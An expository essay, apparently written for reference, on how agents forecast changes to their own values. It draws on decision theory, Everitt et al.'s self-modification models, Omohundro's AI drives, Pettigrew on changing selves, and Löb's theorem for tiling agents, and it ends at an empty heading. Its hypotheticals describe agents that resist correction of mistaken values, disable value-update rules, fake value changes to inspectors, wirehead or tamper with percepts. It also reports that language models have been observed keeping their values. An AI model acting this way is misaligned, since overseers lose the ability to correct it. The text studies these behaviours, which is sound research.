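# Using a world model to forecast the consequences of changing one's own values

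## What does it take to forecast a change in one's own values?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People are agents, and so are chess programs and some robots. Most theories of choice assume that an agent's actions change the world but not the agent. Some agents, though, can also change themselves. A program with access to its own source code can rewrite it, and a person can enter a monastery expecting to come out wanting different things. To decide whether to make such a change, the agent has to forecast what it would do afterwards and what would follow from that. Most of the formal work on this problem concerns artificial agents, because code is much easier to edit than a brain.

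### The parts of an agent

An agent's world model is the part that predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Forecasting a change in one's own values requires a world model in the narrower sense.

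The agent's values take the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Its policy is the rule that says what it does in each situation. Expected utility connects the three. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · u(x)

It then takes the action with the highest total, and a policy that always does so is optimal for that world model and utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette when the egg may be rotten. Suppose a large omelette is worth 10 to the cook, a small one 7 and a ruined one 0. If the chance of a rotten egg is 10 percent, cracking it has an expected utility of 9, so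 the cook should crack it. If the chance is 40 percent, the expected utility is only 6, so the cook should make the small omelette. The decision changes because the cook's world model is different, even though the cook's tastes are the same.

### An action that changes the agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) extends this picture by splitting every action into two parts. One part acts on the world in the usual way, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have at the next step. Selecting anything other than the present one counts as self-modification. This definition covers both a program that rewrites its own code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, since both will act differently from then on. It does not cover ordinary learning, because a program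 that plays better after a thousand games has followed the same rule throughout, and that rule takes past games into account.

The successor is the agent that exists after the change, whether it is a modified version of the original agent or a new one that the original built. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings has no special control over its future self, which is "just another part of the environment". So building a successor that shares one's goals is much the same task as keeping one's own goals stable over time.

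A world model has to predict more when an agent modifies itself than when it takes an ordinary action. Besides how the world will respond, it has to predict which successor the change will produce and what that successor will do in the situations it meets. An error about the successor carries over into the predictions of its behavior and of the world's response.

Take an assistant, a program that answers questions and values accurate answers. It assigns a utility of 1 to each accurate answer and 0 to any other. Its developers offer it a change after which it would value popular answers, the ones users like, in just the same way. For the next 100 questions its world model gives this forecast:

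| | Accurate answers | Popular answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 60 |
| Changed | 65 | 90 |

A row can add up to more than 100 because many answers are both accurate and popular. The assistant should refuse the change if it judges by its present values, since the score falls from 80 to 65, but accept it if it judges by the values it would have afterwards, since the score rises from 60 to 90. Both judgments use the same forecast, so better information about users or questions won't necessarily make them agree.

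It also doesn't help that the gain of 30 is larger than the loss of 15. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The assistant could give itself ten points per accurate answer instead of one, and the loss would become 150 without any change in its preferences.

The lower row of the table differs from the upper row only because the world model predicts how the successor would answer. A model that assumed the assistant would keep answering as it does now would put 80 and 60 in both rows, and the change would seem to make no difference by either standard.

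### Where the forecast becomes circular

The assistant has already run into one circularity in scoring the forecast, since the values it uses to judge the change may be the ones the change would replace. If it judges by accuracy, it refuses, but accuracy is the value the developers propose to drop, and after the change the assistant would approve of it. Some formal work chooses at the outset which values to judge by. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for example, uses the present utility function to evaluate every possible modification. That choice needs an argument, because the successor could make the same claim for its own values.

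Even if accuracy is the right standard, the assistant still has to trust the figure of 65 and the successor's reasoning on questions that no forecast has covered. The successor will inherit much of that reasoning from the assistant. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain that such an agent would like to argue that its successor reasons much as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. In the second premise, the agent vouches for its own reasoning. An agent that reasons by formal proof becomes inconsistent if it is allowed to argue this way in general, a difficulty that researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

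A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the developers read the forecast of 65 accurate answers, become worried, and add a fact-checking step to the changed assistant, which then gives 72. Had the forecast been 72, they might have added nothing, and the assistant would have given 65. A forecast that is still correct after its own effect is taken into account is called a fixed point, and it is not obvious that one exists in a case like this.

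Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. An agent may have settled which values to judge by and still have no good reason to trust its successor's reasoning. Even if it has solved both problems, publishing its forecast may make the forecast wrong.

### What a change can touch

The developers offered to change the assistant's values, but they could instead have offered to change its policy directly, for example by making it cite a source in every answer. They could also have offered to change its reasoning, by giving it more time per question or a new method of inference, or to replace its world model.

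A change of values can produce whatever a change of policy can, at least for an agent that cannot modify itself further. Everitt and colleagues observe that, for any policy, one can define a utility function that takes its maximum value exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, so an agent with that utility function will follow the policy. Their two models cover changes to policy and to values, but neither lets the agent alter its belief, which is their term for the world model.

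A change to the world model is the hardest kind to judge, because the agent has to use its present model to decide whether the proposed one is better. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (Pérez Carballo, 2023) explains that, under the standard scoring rules, a set of probabilities always has a better expected score, calculated with those same probabilities, than any rival set over the same propositions. Suppose the present model puts the chance of rain at 70 percent and a proposed replacement puts it at 90. Let the penalty be the squared distance between the probability and what happens, with 1 for rain and 0 for none, so that lower is better. Calculated with the present model's probabilities, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the replacement's is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The agent would therefore expect the replacement to do worse,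 even if 90 percent is nearer the truth. This result applies to a rival whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can consistently expect to do better with a model that will be updated on further evidence, because it does not yet know what probabilities that evidence will lead to.

If the new model uses different concepts, the comparison may be impossible. The old model assigns no probabilities to some of the new model's propositions, so in general it yields no definite expected score for the new model. Even when the score is defined, it can mislead. Pérez Carballo shows that, under the same squared penalty, a model that is uncertain about anything gives a better expected score to a version of itself that has opinions only on what it is already certain about. For example, if the weather forecaster is unsure whether it will rain, it would expect a better score from having no opinion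 about rain.

An agent's values can also go wrong when its world model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Someone then replaces its physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its utility function refers to things that the new model may not contain. De Blanc offers a repair for small cases. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. The method searches for the translation between the two models that makes their predictions agree best, and this puts the goal at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method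 ad hoc, and it takes too much computation to use on large models. Without such a translation, an agent that upgrades its world model may unintentionally end up with values that no longer rank anything.

The four parts may not be separable. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover an approximate world model from its policy alone, by watching how it chooses between goals. If the agent achieves goals of up to 101 steps at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent would, the estimated probability of a transition whose true probability is 0.5 will be off by at most about 0.075. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and reaches a similar conclusion for less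 general agents. In such agents, the world model may not be a separate module that a designer can hold fixed while changing the rest.

### Successors that reason better

A change that improves an agent's reasoning is harder to check, because the agent can't work out what its successor would do in each situation and see whether it likes the result. If it could, Soares and Fallenstein note, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The agent must therefore be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

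Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual illustration. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. But they were confident that it would try to win, because they knew how it searched through possible games. As a program gets stronger, one can be more confident of the final result but less confident of the next move.

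As one reader of the entry objects, a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by doing its calculations on paper. But that person would be running Deep Blue by hand, and would finish long after the game was over. Similarly, an agent gains little from a successor if it has to do all of the successor's thinking before approving it.

The agent is left to judge its successor by general properties, such as having good reason to think that each of its actions serves the goal. People often make this kind of judgment. Demski and Garrabrant mention a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city and leaves the individual steps to a later self. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player cannot know what the thoughts will be, only that they will be directed at winning.

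Establishing such properties is harder than stating them. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general in charge of a whole war. Engineers could use existing program verification methods to ensure that the drone obeys fixed rules of engagement, but the general would devise strategies that nobody had listed in advance. Standard expected utility theory helps little here, because it assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent could deduce its successor's every move from a full description of the successor, so it would never have to decide whether to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

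### Fine-tuning as a change of values

The closest current practice to the assistant's choice is fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a chosen dataset. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In fine-tuning, a training program typically runs the model on an example, measures the error in its prediction, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over the whole dataset. To shift the assistant's values towards popularity, its developers could collect questions and the answers users liked best, then train it on those.

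The trained model is a successor in the sense used above. It usually keeps most of its predecessor's knowledge and skill but chooses differently between possible answers. This only partly resembles an agent changing its own values. Developers normally decide on the training, so a forecast by the model would be advice to them rather than part of its own decision. A language model also has no separate utility function that developers could replace. Zhu describes how a single predictive model can supply both a policy, by predicting the next action from the context, and a world model, by predicting what follows an action. Training meant to change one may therefore also change the other.

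This makes the outcome hard to classify. Suppose the fine-tuned assistant does give 65 accurate answers where it used to give 80. That count is consistent with two explanations. The assistant may still represent the accurate answer internally but give the popular one, which would be a change in its values, or the training may have altered what it represents as true, which would be a change in its world model.

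## Should the old values or the new ones judge the change?

The usual answer is that the old values should judge, because they are the ones the agent has when it decides. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which concludes that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to give it the goal of burning them. The agent foresees that it would burn books if it had the new goal, and it refuses because that outcome is bad by its present values.

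The same reasoning applies to milder changes. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Researchers have observed language models acting to keep their current values.

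The argument holds only if the agent foresees how the change will alter its later behavior and scores the result by its current values. Everitt and colleagues built a formal model to find out what happens when an agent does only one of these, or neither.

### Three ways to score a change

In the model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes in response. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief, or world model, predicts the next percept, and its utility function scores each history between 0 and 1. To value a whole future, the agent adds up the utilities of all the steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

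utility now + γ · utility one step later + γ² · utility two steps later + …

This total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

Each action also selects the agent's next policy or utility function. A value function is a rule for working out how good such an action is. Let h be the history so far, a the action, and h′ the history after the action and the next percept. E stands for the expected value over possible percepts. The agent now has the utility function u, and the action would install u⁺. The agent is assessing a policy π, and the action would install π⁺. V is the value of everything that follows, by the same rule. The three value functions are then:

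Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u⁺(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π⁺) ]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the whole future by its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy, π, however it changes itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that it will follow π⁺ after the change.

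Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The interface has a bug. By typing a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that gives every history the value 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per step when it tries to win, and that it would earn only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. Suppose also that it can still make a good move in the step in which it changes itself. The three value functions then give these totals:

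| | Keep the chess values | Install the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it will then rate every position as perfect. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it expects to keep playing well either way. The realistic agent expects 0.5 from the present step and 0.1 from each later one, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it keeps its current values.

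Everitt and colleagues proved that, in any environment, a policy that always installs the constant utility function is optimal for the hedonistic agent, because it reaches the maximum total of 1/(1 − γ). This holds even if the agent correctly foresees how badly it will play afterwards. After the change, the agent might not care whether anyone shut it down. At worst, it would care only about surviving to go on enjoying its high scores, and people might find it hard to stop.

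For the ignorant agent, they proved that two policies have the same value if they differ only in one self-modification. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore modify itself or not, and the change may make it perform very badly, for instance by damaging its own circuits. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent.

The hedonistic result is a serious objection to letting the new values judge. If an agent can choose any new values, judging by them is no real test, because it can always choose a utility function that rates every outcome highly. The assistant described earlier could only switch to valuing popularity, so its forecast under the new values at least depended on what it would do.

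### Why a realistic agent keeps its values

The main theorem shows that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every later step its current policy will choose an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have chosen. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, but only in ways that are no worse by its original values.

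The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would choose badly after one particular percept. It could instead take the same action on the world and keep its original policy. Each percept has the same probability in both cases, because the choice of policy does not affect how the world responds to that action. After the particular percept, the successor does worse than the original policy would, and after every other percept it does no better. The agent gives every percept some probability, so the successor has a lower expected value, and an agent choosing optimally would not select it. The policy at the next step must therefore choose optimally too, and the same argument applies to each later step.

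Bill Hibbard had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He assumed that his agent changes its policy only if the change brings a strict improvement, and showed that it then never changes its policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that this also holds for ignorant agents, because an ignorant agent sees no gain in any change and the assumption rules out changes without a gain. Their own theorem does not need this assumption, since it shows that any changes a realistic agent makes are harmless no matter how the agent breaks ties.

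The theorem does depend on other assumptions:

- The agent starts with an optimal policy and knows exactly what each modification would do to it.
- Neither the percepts nor the utilities depend on how the agent has modified itself. In particular, nobody can look inside the agent and treat it differently because of its values.
- Only the agent can modify itself, and it cannot modify its belief.
- The utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a constant factor.

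The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time. Real agents have less power over themselves, but a result that holds for the more powerful agent also holds for them. The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor might have terrible plans for situations it will never reach. The theorem also does not stop the agent from tampering with its percepts, for example by altering the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

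*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) revisits the earlier proof and compares its assumptions with a more realistic design, which breaks four of them. The agent in this design can only approximate the calculations, learns the value of actions from experience instead of calculating ahead, sometimes acts at random, and can be altered by its surroundings. Hibbard suggests that designers estimate the probability that such an agent will depart from its intended design and look for ways to reduce that probability, instead of seeking a proof.

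Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that the old values are the right standard for judging the change. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, and they call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well on that measure. If the designers made a mistake in the original function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. It may also remove useful habits. For example, designers sometimes make an agent try random actions to learn more about its surroundings, but a realistic agent may stop doing this because it usually lowers expected utility.

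### When the agent makes mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents that are not perfectly rational. Such an agent may sometimes choose worse actions than the best available, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, have a slightly wrong belief or discount the future too steeply. For each of these four imperfections, the paper works out how much value the agent could lose from step t onward in the worst case, compared with the best it could still achieve from then on.

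| Imperfection | Bound on the loss from step t onward |
|---|---|
| Choices within ε of the best total | ε/γ^(t−1), but never more than 1/(1 − γ) |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Belief wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Discount too steep | Depends on the right and wrong discount factors, not on t |

The loss can grow over time only if the agent chooses imperfectly, and it can then grow exponentially. Because the agent discounts the future, at the start it weights a loss that begins at step t by only γ^(t−1). A successor that will eventually do great damage can therefore still be within ε of the best choice.

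Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The agent could pass control through a series of successors that act perfectly for 44 steps and as badly as possible forever after. Once the bad behavior begins, the loss is 10, the maximum possible. Discounted to the start, that loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. This is less than ε, so the original agent still counts as nearly optimal. An agent that cannot modify itself, and whose policy is within ε of the best in every situation, will still be following that policy at step 45, so its loss from then on cannot exceed 0.1.

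The other imperfections do not grow in this way. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function chooses the best actions according to that function, and it has no reason to correct the function or to choose a successor that would do otherwise. If γ is 0.9 and the function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent can lose at most 0.2, whether one counts from step 1 or step 1,000. If its belief is wrong by 0.01, the limit is about 1.65.

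These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this much. Their model leaves out human operators who could correct the agent. The agent never loses more than ε by its own discounted standard, so the growing loss matters only to someone who cares about later steps for their own sake. That may include its developers, if they added discounting only to make the calculations manageable and wanted the agent to perform well for years. The agent can deteriorate faster under a steeper discount.

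Setting ε to 0 recovers the theorem for perfectly rational agents, with a simpler proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only with probability 1, not for every sequence of percepts. The difference disappears if the agent gives every percept positive probability, as the definitions in both papers require.

### Changes that the old values approve

An agent that judges by its present values can still have good reasons to change them, such as when others can read its values and treat it differently because of them. Omohundro mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system that agrees to value obeying the law to stay out of prison.

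Suppose a robot plays one game an hour and values only the number of chess games it plays. Its club gives it 100 hours a year. The club can inspect its utility function, and it offers 300 hours in advance if the robot changes its values so that it wants to play whichever game a visitor asks for. Half the visitors ask for chess and half for checkers. The robot will play 100 games of chess if it refuses and 150 if it accepts. By its present values it should accept, even though it will then spend half its time on a game it now considers worthless.

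This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because that theorem assumes that what happens to the agent doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Here, the number of hours depends on how the agent has modified itself.

The robot could not get the same result with a promise, because the club knows that once the robot had its 300 hours, it could break its word and play 300 games of chess. The robot might try to fake the change. Suppose the club discovers a fake with probability p and then gives the robot no hours. Faking gives an expected 300 × (1 − p) games of chess, so a real change is better only if p is above one half. The robot therefore has a reason to change only if the club can read its values fairly easily.

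The robot also has to forecast what it will do later. Suppose another club, where everyone asks for checkers, may offer it 500 hours. With its new values, the robot would move there and never play chess again. If the probability of such an offer is q, changing its values gives an expected 150 × (1 − q) games of chess, which is more than 100 only if q is below one third. An agent that forecast only the immediate reward could therefore make a change that is worse by its present values once the later consequences are counted.

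A readable change can also help an agent make threats. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro describes an agent that begins to value retaliation against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveals this to its opponents. They have reason to believe that it would carry out a threat, so they are less likely to attack. The lecture also mentions two stranger exceptions. An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, to save memory. An agent might also have a utility function that refers to itself. For example, if its utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero, it does best by overwriting that function with zero.

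Another reason to accept a change is that the agent is unsure what it values. The researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. Hibbard points out that the average of these functions, weighted by their probabilities, is itself a utility function:

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) · u(h)

From outside, such an agent seems to change its values as it learns. In fact u′ stays the same, and only the evidence changes.

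Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it should value chess and a 40 percent chance that it should value checkers, with each game of the right kind worth 1. If it plays chess without finding out, it expects 0.6 per game. If it can ask its owner and then play the right game, it expects 1, so it has a reason to ask. Now suppose a second robot values only chess, but its designers have built in a rule that will overwrite its values if the owner says checkers. By its present values, asking gives an expected 0.6 per game, because there is a 40 percent chance that it will end up playing checkers. Disabling the rule gives 1, so it has a reason to disable the rule. This is why Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will try to stop learning if learning works by replacing its utility function.

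An agent may also want its values to improve. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and regards joking as a waste of time. But Giang would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He has a reason to spend more time with Gail, because he expects his preferences to move towards Gail's if he does.

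Giang wants to become a little less serious, but the model of Everitt and colleagues cannot represent that wish. In that model, utility depends on what the agent does to the world and what it observes, and never on which values it has. Giang's utility function would have to include his own values among the things he cares about. It would also limit how much he should change, so a forecast that Gail's company would leave him unable to take anything seriously would count against seeing her.

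### Choosing for a later self

In each of these cases, the decision still rests on the old values. When people choose for themselves, this can seem unfair to their future selves, who will live with the result. Pettigrew took up the subject after struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends, but he had seen some people come to value time with their children more after becoming parents. His present values might count against adopting, while the values he would have as a parent would favor it.

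Letting the later values decide does not work either, because they may favor whichever option the person did not choose. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will not meet them, and she will wish she had not bothered. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and will wish she had written it.

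A later self may also approve too easily. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and her child will not face this risk. Deborah now strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She can predict that she would be glad of either choice, but this hardly seems a good reason to conceive now.

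Pettigrew's solution is to count the values of several selves. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he compares a person to a corporate body made up of past, present and future selves with different values. The utility of each possible outcome is a weighted average of its utilities for these selves. The person then calculates expected utility using their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

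He applies this to Aneri, who is choosing between a job as a conservation officer and training for the police. She currently values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But people often take on the values of their profession, and in the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Suppose the conservation job is worth 8 to her and would leave her values as they are, while the police job is worth 3 by her present values and 9 by the values it would give her. If her present self has weight w and her future self has weight 1 − w, the police job scores 3w + 9(1 − w). This is more than 8, and she should join the police, only if w is less than one sixth.

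The main objection is that Pettigrew's theory does not settle what the weights should be. Burri, in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), illustrates this with Fernanda, who is deciding what to do with a tenth of her retirement savings. She now wants to spend it on quirky portraits, but she knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, which favors the portraits. Burri replies that one could reasonably give more weight to Fernanda's later self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, so it can support either choice. The theory also requires the utilities of different selves to be on a common scale, which utility functions do not provide. Pettigrew discusses several ways to construct one.

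Weighing the selves is riskier for an agent that can choose its new values freely than for Aneri. Her options are much more limited, since no career on offer would make her perfectly satisfied with everything. The realistic agent puts all the weight on its present values, and the hedonistic agent puts it all on its future ones. If the chess agent with the faulty interface gave half the weight to each, keeping its values would score 5 and installing the constant utility function would score 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.7, so it would make the change. It would also do so with any other weight on its present values below about 0.58.

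All these calculations assume that people can predict what they will come to value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that they sometimes can't. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not learn without having it, such as what it is like to be a parent. If it may also change what they value, they don't know how good the outcome would be for the person they would become, so they have no figure to put into the calculation, whether the old self's values or the new self's get more weight.

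The main reply is that people can treat their later utilities as one more thing they are uncertain about. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can ask people who already have. Suppose their answers suggest a 70 percent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to the person's later self and a 30 percent chance that it would be worth 2. The expected value is 7.6, which the person can compare with the value of remaining childless without knowing what parenthood is like. Paul objects that people who decide this way rely on statistics about others instead of their own point of view, so the choice is not authentically theirs. Unlike the original complaint, this objection applies even if the forecast is accurate.

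## Why can an agent not prove that its successor will reason soundly?

After an agent has settled which values to use in judging a change, it still has to rely on its successor's reasoning. If the agent reasons by formal proof, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 sets an exact limit on how far it can justify that reliance. By 2013, researchers were applying the theorem to AI systems that modify themselves.

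### Proof systems and soundness

A proof system consists of axioms, which are sentences one may assume, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. A sentence is provable if some proof ends with it. Two standard systems are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ZFC, a theory of sets strong enough for nearly all of mathematics.

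A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the added axiom is false, but adding it leads to no contradiction. An agent that acted on such a system's theorems could make mistakes without ever contradicting itself.

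Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every sentence and every proof a code number. "There is a proof of P" then becomes a statement about numbers, so a system that can do arithmetic can also express facts about its own proofs. Let T be such a system, and let □P stand for "T proves P". T is sound if □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") holds for every sentence P.

### Löb's theorem

One might expect a good system to prove □P → P for every P. Löb showed that this cannot happen in a consistent system:

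If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" only for the sentences it already proves. Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences equivalent to their own provability. If H is such a sentence, T proves □H → H from the definition of H, so by Löb's theorem it also proves H.

Löb's theorem also applies to the sentence 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proves this claim, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

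The proof of Löb's theorem uses three conditions on provability, all of which hold for Peano arithmetic and ZFC:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T proves □A. Given an actual proof, T can verify it by calculation.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- **Positive introspection:** T proves □A → □□A. In other words, T proves that whatever is provable is provably so.

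It also needs a sentence ψ for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), where the double arrow means "if and only if". In words, ψ is "If this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel's coding makes it possible to construct such a sentence for any P. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → P), which is half of the definition of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → P)), by necessitation.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by distribution.
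4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by distribution again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by positive introspection.
6. □ψ → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → P, from line 6 and the supposition that □P → P.
8. ψ, because line 7 is the sentence to which ψ is equivalent.
9. □ψ, by necessitation.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition enters only at line 7. Everything before it holds for any P, true or false.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so the theorem is relevant to real machines even though they can't search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch uses this version to design programs that read each other's code and cooperate when each can prove that the other will.

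### Agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff brought the theorem into AI research in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The paper considers agents that take an action only after proving that it serves their goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted such an agent to be able to approve a successor of the same kind, which could then approve its own successor, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. More generally, a property tiles if an agent with that property has no motive to remove it from its later self or its successors.

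Suppose program A controls the valve that fills a water tank. Its goal is that the tank never overflows, and it moves the valve only after proving in T that the movement is safe. It is considering whether to hand the valve to program B, which is faster but has the same goal and also acts only on proofs in T. By reading B's code, A can prove this:

If B takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.

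To approve B, it needs this:

If B takes action b, then b is safe.

The missing step is "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. The Vingean principle rules out checking B's possible actions one by one in advance, so A needs the step for all actions at once. But if T proved the step for all actions, it would prove every action safe, including opening the valve on a full tank. So A must either do without the general step or use a system whose safety proofs are worthless, a dilemma called the Löbian obstacle.

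If T is sound, every action B takes is safe. A person who trusts T can therefore immediately conclude that B is reliable, but A can't prove this in T.

The obstacle also affects agents that compare expected utilities. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests alternatives. The agent doesn't fully trust this component, so it accepts a suggestion only with a proof in T that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, anyone who believes T is sound can see that the agent will never choose an action with a lower expected utility. But the agent cannot use this argument to approve a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that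 T is sound.

If the agent's designers added an axiom to T stating that everything the enlarged T proves is true, then by Löb's theorem the enlarged T would prove that every action the successor might take is at least as good as its fallback. The fallback would then have to be the worst of all possible policies. In this model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is also choosing a successor, so if it cannot trust a copy of itself, it cannot justify staying as it is either.

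A version of the problem arises even with an assistant that has no power to act. Weaver describes a machine that builds a helper to search for proofs in the machine's own system. When the helper reports that it has proved P, the machine cannot conclude that P is true. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. The machine may also have a short proof that a proof of P exists, but the proof of P may be too long for any computer to write out, so the machine cannot check it.

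### A chain of weaker systems

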